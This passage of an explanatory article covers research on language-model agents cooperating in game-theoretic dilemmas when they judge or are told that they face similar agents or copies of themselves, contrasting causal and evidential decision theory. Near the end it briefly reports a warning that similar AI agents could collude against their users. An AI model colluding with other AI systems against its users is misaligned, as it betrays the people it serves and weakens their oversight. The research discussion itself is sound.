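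In this equilibrium, as in the similarity-based games that Oesterheld and colleagues studied, someone has to give the agents a similarity score. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that work out for themselves how similar other agents are. A standard Bayesian agent weighs hypotheses about its environment and updates them on what it perceives. An embedded Bayesian agent weighs hypotheses about whole "universes" that include its own actions, so it predicts those actions as well as other agents' and updates on both.

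Suppose such an agent is about to play a game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. It thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it lives in a universe where both players cooperate, a 40 per cent chance that both defect, and a 10 per cent chance of each outcome in which only one player cooperates.

1. The agent supposes that it cooperates, which rules out the universes where it defects.
2. The other player cooperates in four-fifths of what remains, so the agent expects 1.6.
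3. It then supposes that it defects. The other player now cooperates in only one-fifth of what remains, so the agent expects 1.4.
4. It therefore cooperates.

This is EDT applied to beliefs in which the agent's behaviour is linked to that of others. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link by mutual information, which is how much the agent would learn about its environment by learning its own policy. In this example it is about 0.28 bits. If it were zero, an embedded agent would behave exactly like a standard one.

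They argue that agents can reasonably start with linked beliefs. Agents may be copies of the same base model, or may arrive separately at the same solution to a problem. A universe containing similar agents also takes less information to describe than one in which every agent is different, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses will give it more weight.

These beliefs improve the agent's predictions but do not force it to cooperate. A causal agent could hold the same beliefs without updating them on an act it was only considering. It would then put the other player's chance of cooperating at one half whichever act it considered, expect a payoff of 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, and defect. Meulemans and colleagues describe this alternative but choose the evidential version, partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation and partly because today's models estimate conditional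 probabilities and do not easily allow for causal interventions.

Meulemans and colleagues also replace the Nash equilibrium with two alternatives. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one for it given the true similarities between the agents. In the subjective version, each policy need only be best according to the agent's own beliefs, which may differ from those of other agents. The researchers prove that embedded agents come close to a subjective equilibrium in repeated games if their initial beliefs give some weight to the universe they are actually in. They need further conditions to show that the agents approach an embedded equilibrium, because an agent that always cooperates may never find out whether it was right about what would have happened if it had defected.

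Like any evidential agent, an embedded agent must also give every possible act some probability.

A follow-up, *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), applies this theory to foundation models, the broadly trained models behind today's agents. It reports that such agents consistently settle into stable cooperation when they plan optimally in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents infer similarity from the history of their play with each other, or from how each has played against the same third parties, rather than receiving a score.

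This is compatible with the finding that models defect in one-shot games when they know nothing about the other player. A history of play gives an agent evidence that the two behave alike. If more rounds are to come, it can also give the agent reason to expect the other to repay cooperation, so cooperation in a final round would be better evidence that the agent is reasoning from similarity.

### Models told that they face themselves

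Other researchers omit the score and tell a model that it is playing against itself. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with thirteen models in one-shot games without communication. They scaled each pair's combined payoff so that −1 is the worst possible outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium and 1 is the best possible outcome.

Most models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma. These scores may not reflect partial cooperation, because random play can also produce scores in this range. Two players who each toss a coin average 0.5 with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 0.625 with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The study compares the models with the Nash equilibrium rather than with models that did not know whom they faced, so it does not show how much that information changed their choices.

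In games where players do best by choosing differently, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, much worse than random play usually would. Two copies kept making the same choice even though it hurt them both. Sinishaw and colleagues conclude that shared identity helps models when they need to match and harms them when they need to differ. The copies in Hofstadter's telegram puzzle have the same problem. But matching does not show that a model has reasoned about its copy, since both runs may simply favor the same option.

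Long and Teplica compared models told that they were playing "another AI agent" with models told that they were playing themselves, though in the two-player games the second description was false. The models played 20 rounds of a public goods game, receiving ten points each round and choosing how many to contribute. In the two-player version, each contributed point returned 0.8 points to each player. Contributing a point therefore left the contributor 0.2 points worse off, but if both players contributed one, each gained 0.6.

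In the first study, models' average contributions changed by up to about four points when they believed they were facing themselves. The direction depended mainly on their instructions. Apart from Llama 4, models told to pursue the common good tended to contribute less, while models told to maximise their own payoff contributed more. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both told to maximise their own payoff, each contributed about three points more when paired with each other.

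Selfish players cooperated more with supposed copies, as one would expect on the by-product view. But most of the effect vanished when Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and no longer asked for reasons. The selfish pair then contributed only 0.1 and 0.5 points more. Some of Sonnet's earlier answers suggest that the repeated reminders had made it suspicious.

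In a third study, four instances of the same model played together. When told to pursue the common good, Sonnet contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was also told that it was playing itself, the reverse of the first result. Among models told to act selfishly, Qwen3 contributed more and Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change. Knowing that it faces itself can affect a model's behaviour, but these experiments do not establish a consistent pattern. Because the game was repeated, a model could also have contributed to encourage later contributions from the others.

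### What the models' choices can show

Experiments like these can show how a particular model responds to a given description of the other player, which matters to anyone who uses it to negotiate. Kundu and colleagues warn that cooperation may not always be welcome, because similar agents could also collude against their users. A result for one model may not hold for its successor. Affonso found that the cooperation rate of OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while that of Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent.

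The experiments can also expose mistakes that neither causal nor evidential decision theorists would defend, without settling which theory is right. For example, a model might cooperate with a player described as 90 per cent similar but defect against one described as 10 per cent different, although the two descriptions are equivalent. A model might also cooperate because of a coin toss that gives it no evidence about what the other player will do.

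At a score of 100 per cent, GPT-5.4 mini defected, as CDT recommends, while six models cooperated, as EDT recommends. The number of models on each side does not show which theory is right. The models learned from human writing and their developers then trained them further, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Causal theorists also already accept that pairs who cooperate earn more.

In 2025, Caspar Oesterheld and four co-authors published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems and found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to EDT. Anthropic saw the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, according to Kundu and colleagues. This would be some evidence for EDT if the skills that make a model capable also made it a better judge of decision theories. But although developers can check a model's answers in mathematics or programming, nobody can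 mark its answer to Newcomb's problem without first assuming which theory is right. The trend could instead reflect the more capable models' training data or training methods.

Kundu and colleagues present their equilibrium as a description of how models behave, and doubt they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would follow it. The equilibrium assumes some evidential reasoning, so a causal decision theorist could accept every similarity score in their experiments and still defect.
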